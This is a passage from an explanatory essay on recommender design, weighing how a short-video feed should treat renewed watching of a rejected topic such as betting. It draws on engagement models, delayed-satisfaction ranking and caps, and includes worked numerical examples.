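Users also don't always think more carefully when they reject a post than when they watch one. For *Designing for the Bittersweet*, Lustig, Konrad and Brubaker (2022) interviewed 20 Facebook users who had recently seen an old post about a sensitive event in their lives. One father, who was struggling with his son, came across a photo of his own father, who had died 18 years earlier. He cried as he went to sleep that night but also found the experience beautiful and uplifting. If he had pressed "Not interested" as soon as he felt grief, he would have rejected something he valued.

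Overruling people also has drawbacks. Someone who has taken up cooking again, watches a dozen recipes and still sees hardly any in her feed may decide that the app is broken, or resent the platform for acting as if it knows what she wants better than she does.

### The case for holding to what she said

The main argument on the other side is that watching can be impulsive. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to eating potato chips at a party. A host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied the bowl can't tell whether the guest wants more chips or wants the bowl moved away.

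The feed itself may also have prompted the user to watch again. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a large short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to rest. In a randomised experiment, the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender learned from people's responses to the boosted videos that they liked celebrity content, and kept showing it to them.

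They see this as correcting a mistaken estimate, since people got more of what they turned out to like. It failed by the campaign's own standard, because people were supposed to be asleep. The usage figures are consistent with both views. None of these users had rejected celebrity videos, but a betting clip that the feed shows as a test could revive a user's old interest in betting in the same way.

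A feed supplies nearly everything its users watch, so a platform that ignored every watch it had prompted would learn almost nothing. It could instead count those watches but give more weight to what a user seeks out. Searching for betting odds is better evidence that she has changed her mind than watching a clip that appeared in her feed, although a craving can also lead to a search.

It seems best for the feed to keep following the user's rejection at first, because wrongly withholding betting clips is easier to correct than wrongly recommending them. A user who wants the clips back can search for them or remove the rejection, while one who has lapsed would be shown more of them just when she finds them hard to resist. This argument only works if the platform makes rejections easy to find and undo.

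### Why more watching can mean less benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues model the party guest as a user with two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability *p*, which they call the content's moreishness. If it does, the user continues without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue.

The reflective self has its own appetite. After each item it still wants more with probability *q*, so on average it wants 1/(1 − *q*) items. Each of those has an average value *v*. Every item, wanted or not, also costs *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Once the reflective self has had enough, the impulsive self keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. This gives

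benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self avoids the platform altogether. The table shows what happens as content becomes more moreish, with *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9.

| Moreishness *p* | Items she wants | Items she watches | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
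| 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 10 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, her sessions nearly double in length, but she loses nine-tenths of the benefit. A platform that measured only session length would see steady improvement until she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. Here that level is 10/11, and she watches 20 items.

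Another user might also watch 20 items because she wants all of them (*q* = 0.95 and *p* = 0), and her benefit is 20. The platform can't distinguish her from the user who gets nothing by session length. For the same reason, if someone who had lapsed would also have watched six more betting clips, the platform learns little from those views about whether our user has changed her mind.

In this model, maximising engagement still gives users nearly the best result available if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The model has limits when applied to betting, because it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that should count, and it leaves out how past consumption changes a person, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge is part of addiction.

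### Ranking by later satisfaction

A platform could look beyond the session for signs of what a user values. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using return visits. They assume that impulsive enjoyment brings people back soon or not at all, while content that was useful to them keeps bringing them back for longer. In their model, the rate at which a user visits is

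visit rate = base rate + Σ (*a*₁*b*₁e^(−*b*₁*t*) + *a*₂*b*₂e^(−*b*₂*t*))

The sum runs over past visits, and *t* is the time since each one. The first term is the impulsive pull and the second is the pull of usefulness. The *a*'s set how strong each pull is and the *b*'s set how fast it fades. In most of their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set *b*₁ to 4 and *b*₂ to 1. If the *a*'s are equal, the impulsive pull starts out four times as strong as the pull of usefulness, but after one unit of time it is a fifth as strong.

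Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the timing of visits is enough to separate the pull of usefulness from the pull of impulse, so a recommender could rank by usefulness alone. The method worked on synthetic data, except when both pulls faded at the same rate. It also needs a lot of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. They suggest pooling data from users who behave alike.

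The more serious problem for our user is that this method doesn't model long-term addictive behaviour. A gambling habit can bring her back every weekend for years, and the method would then classify betting clips as useful to her.

Anwar and colleagues compare what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. They give each item an enrichment value, meaning what the user really gets from it, and a temptation value. Both affect choices and ratings, but they assume that enrichment counts for more in ratings. With weights typical of their simulations,

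choice score = 0.25 × enrichment + 0.75 × temptation

rating score = 0.75 × enrichment + 0.25 × temptation

Suppose a betting clip has enrichment 0.1 and temptation 0.9, while a cooking clip has enrichment 0.6 and temptation 0.4. The betting clip scores higher on choice (0.70 to 0.45) but lower on rating (0.30 to 0.55). A platform that knows both scores and the weights can solve the two equations for enrichment and temptation.

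Their recommender uses these estimates to maximise the enrichment of what people actually consume. It outperformed ranking by clicks and ranking by ratings in simulations and on real film ratings combined with simulated choices. It also takes into account what the user would do otherwise. An informational video about language models is unlikely to hold the attention of a user who would otherwise gamble online, but a popular science programme might. Similarly, if a feed replaces betting clips with something dull, the user could turn to a betting app.

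Anwar and colleagues think their results apply more to YouTube or Netflix, where people choose what to watch, than to social feeds, where people consume nearly everything recommended to them. Ratings are also scarce, so a short-video feed would probably need to ask some users the next day whether they were glad they had watched.

### Requiring more evidence

A simpler rule is to learn more slowly from watches after a rejection. The platform keeps the usual update rate of 0.1 for skips, so the topic still fades quickly, but uses 0.02 for watches. The table starts from the estimate of 0.11 that our user reached after 20 skips.

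| Betting clips watched in a row | Estimate at a rate of 0.1 | Estimate at a rate of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 52 | above 0.99 | 0.69 |

A lapse of four clips now hardly matters, and even 20 clips raise the estimate to only 0.41. But a user who has changed her mind needs about 52 watches to reach the estimate that ten produced before. If the topic's share of the feed is again half the estimate, she has to scroll through about 294 videos on all topics instead of 64. At 20 seconds a video, that takes 98 minutes instead of 21.

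The rule is even harsher on people who watch only some of the clips. If someone likes betting videos and watches every second one, her estimate would normally settle at 0.5, and betting would make up 25% of her feed. With the slower rate for watches, the estimate settles at 0.17 and betting makes up about 8%, however long she continues. The slow rate should therefore end at some point, for example once she has watched betting videos on several separate days.

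Luo and colleagues describe a similar delay, an "inaction zone" in which a recommender gets too little evidence to change what it shows. They treat it as a flaw because it can keep users from content they would like. But when a user has rejected a topic, the same delay could protect her. Even so, a higher threshold only separates short episodes of watching from long ones. If our user watches betting clips for a whole week and regrets it, she will pass the threshold just as someone who has changed her mind would.

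### Asking before restoring the topic

The platform can spare the user most of those 52 watches by asking her what she wants. It could hold betting at its current 5% of the feed and run the ordinary, faster estimate in the background, using it only to decide when to ask. That estimate passes 0.5 after six watches in a row, and the app could then remind her that she had asked to see less betting and offer to bring it back. With betting at 5% of the feed, she reaches this point after about 110 videos, compared with 294 under the slower rule.

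*Compass* comes closest to testing such questions. Eight other participants used a version that asked about their preferences while they scrolled, for example when the system couldn't tell whether a video matched one of them. They refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, compared with 0.14 times in the group without prompts. Ease of use scored 84.1 out of 100 with the prompts and 83.2 without, so the questions don't seem to have spoiled the experience.

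This shows that people will answer questions in a feed, at least when they are mostly young, paid to take part and using a new tool. For topics that participants wanted to avoid, Barua and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how much they saw or watched, which is unsurprising because both versions filtered out those topics. Nobody had to answer a question about a topic they had given up but were now tempted to watch.

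The timing of the question matters because she may answer on impulse if it appears right after the sixth clip. The app could wait until she next opens it, preferably on another day, and ask before the first video. If she ignores the question, the rejection should stand. If she says no, the app should wait at least a month before asking again, since otherwise it could keep asking until she gave in. Someone giving up gambling should also be able to turn the question off in advance.

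### Capping the topic's share

A cap lets the topic return, but only to, say, 10% of the feed, so the platform doesn't have to decide whether the user has lapsed or changed her mind. Kleinberg and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this by showing that when a feed mixes several kinds of content at random, its moreishness is the weighted average of theirs. Suppose betting has a moreishness of 0.95 and everything else 0.5. When betting makes up 45% of the feed, the average is 0.70 and she watches 2.4 unwanted items per session. Capping betting at 10% reduces that to 1.2 items.

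The model leaves out the possibility that she keeps scrolling in the hope of another betting clip, and a cap might encourage this. A 10% cap would still allow 20 betting clips in 200 videos, too many for someone who wants none. A cap suits someone who has had too much of a topic better than someone trying to quit it.

The next table compares the feed after our user has watched six betting clips in a row, again assuming the topic share is half the estimate.

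| Rule | Betting's share of the feed | What she must do if she wants it back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 26% | Nothing |
| Slower updating | 11% | Watch about 46 more clips |
| Cap of 10% | 10% | Lift the cap |
| Ask first | 5% | Answer "yes" |

### Discounting history from before the rejection

All these figures assume that the feed ignores what the user watched before the rejection. If it does use those old watches, the platform can give them less weight. In the earlier example with a recent and a lifelong estimate, our user had 89 old watches and 32 skips, and betting returned to her feed after only four new watches. The table shows how many new watches are needed to bring betting back when the old ones count for less.

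| Weight of the old watches | Update rate of 0.1 | Update rate of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 20 |
| Half | 5 | 26 |
| One-tenth | 9 | 43 |
| Old interest erased | 10 | 49 |

Halving the weight of the user's 89 old watches achieves little, because the resulting 44.5 still outnumber her 32 skips. Cutting the weight to one-tenth protects her nearly as well as erasing her old interest would, and the platform can restore the full weight if she confirms that she wants the topic back.

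This rule is gentler on someone whose tastes have changed than slower updating would be. At the ordinary rate, she needs about as many watches as a newcomer to the topic, which seems fair. But the rule can only remove her head start over a newcomer.

### What the platform stands to lose

A platform that earns money from viewing time has a reason to treat every watch as a change of mind. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) describes a simulation in which users who adjusted by clicking less were usually better off, while the platform did best when they kept clicking at a fixed rate.

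The loss may still be small, because it comes only from users who rejected a topic and then watched it again. Suppose such a user watches betting clips for 30 seconds on average and their replacements for 24. Cutting betting from 35% to 10% of her feed reduces her viewing time per video by about 6%. If one user in fifty is like her, the platform's total viewing time falls by about 0.1%. These figures are invented, and the loss would be larger if such users watch more than average or close the app when the betting clips run out.

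Some of that time may not be worth keeping. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user with the longest sessions is also close to leaving for good. In *Learning to Take a Break*, Saig and Rosenfeld warn that pushing people to consume more can burn them out or drive them away, and propose learning when to suggest a break to each user. A stricter rule could make up for the lost viewing time if it keeps people from deleting the app, but an experiment that lasts only a few weeks would probably record the lost time and not the improved retention.

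### Should betting have a stricter rule than cooking?

The right amount of caution depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *c* be the probability that the user has changed her mind, *H* the harm of restoring the topic after a lapse, and *K* the harm of withholding it after a change of mind. Restoring the topic is the better choice when

*c* > *H* / (*H* + *K*)

For cooking, wrongly restoring the topic may be about as harmful as wrongly withholding it, so the platform should restore it once the user has more likely than not changed their mind. If a betting relapse is nine times as harmful as missing a few betting clips, the platform should be 90% sure that the user has changed their mind before restoring betting. Similarly, in Kleinberg and colleagues' analogy, a host can safely refill a bowl of salad without asking, but can't safely do the same with a bowl of chips.

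Another reason for caution about betting is that people can bet on sports entirely online. Kaplan and colleagues cite research that links this to higher rates of addiction. A person who watches a betting clip may be only a few taps from placing a bet.

Setting strictness by topic, however, would require the platform to decide which topics are dangerous, and the answer differs between people. Kaplan and colleagues consider cooking videos fairly innocuous but note that someone might avoid them for mental health reasons. A person recovering from an eating disorder could need a stricter rule for cooking than a casual football fan needs for betting.

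A stricter default for gambling still seems justified, because it would affect only people who had already rejected the topic. When a user rejects any topic, the platform could also offer an option such as "keep this away even if I watch it".

Platforms could check these defaults with a small survey. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using scarce survey answers to learn which kinds of content are moreish, rather than to rank every item. A day after people resumed watching a rejected topic, a platform could ask them whether they wanted it back. If 80% said yes for cooking and 20% for betting, the ordinary updating rule would be roughly right for cooking but wrong for most people who had rejected betting.
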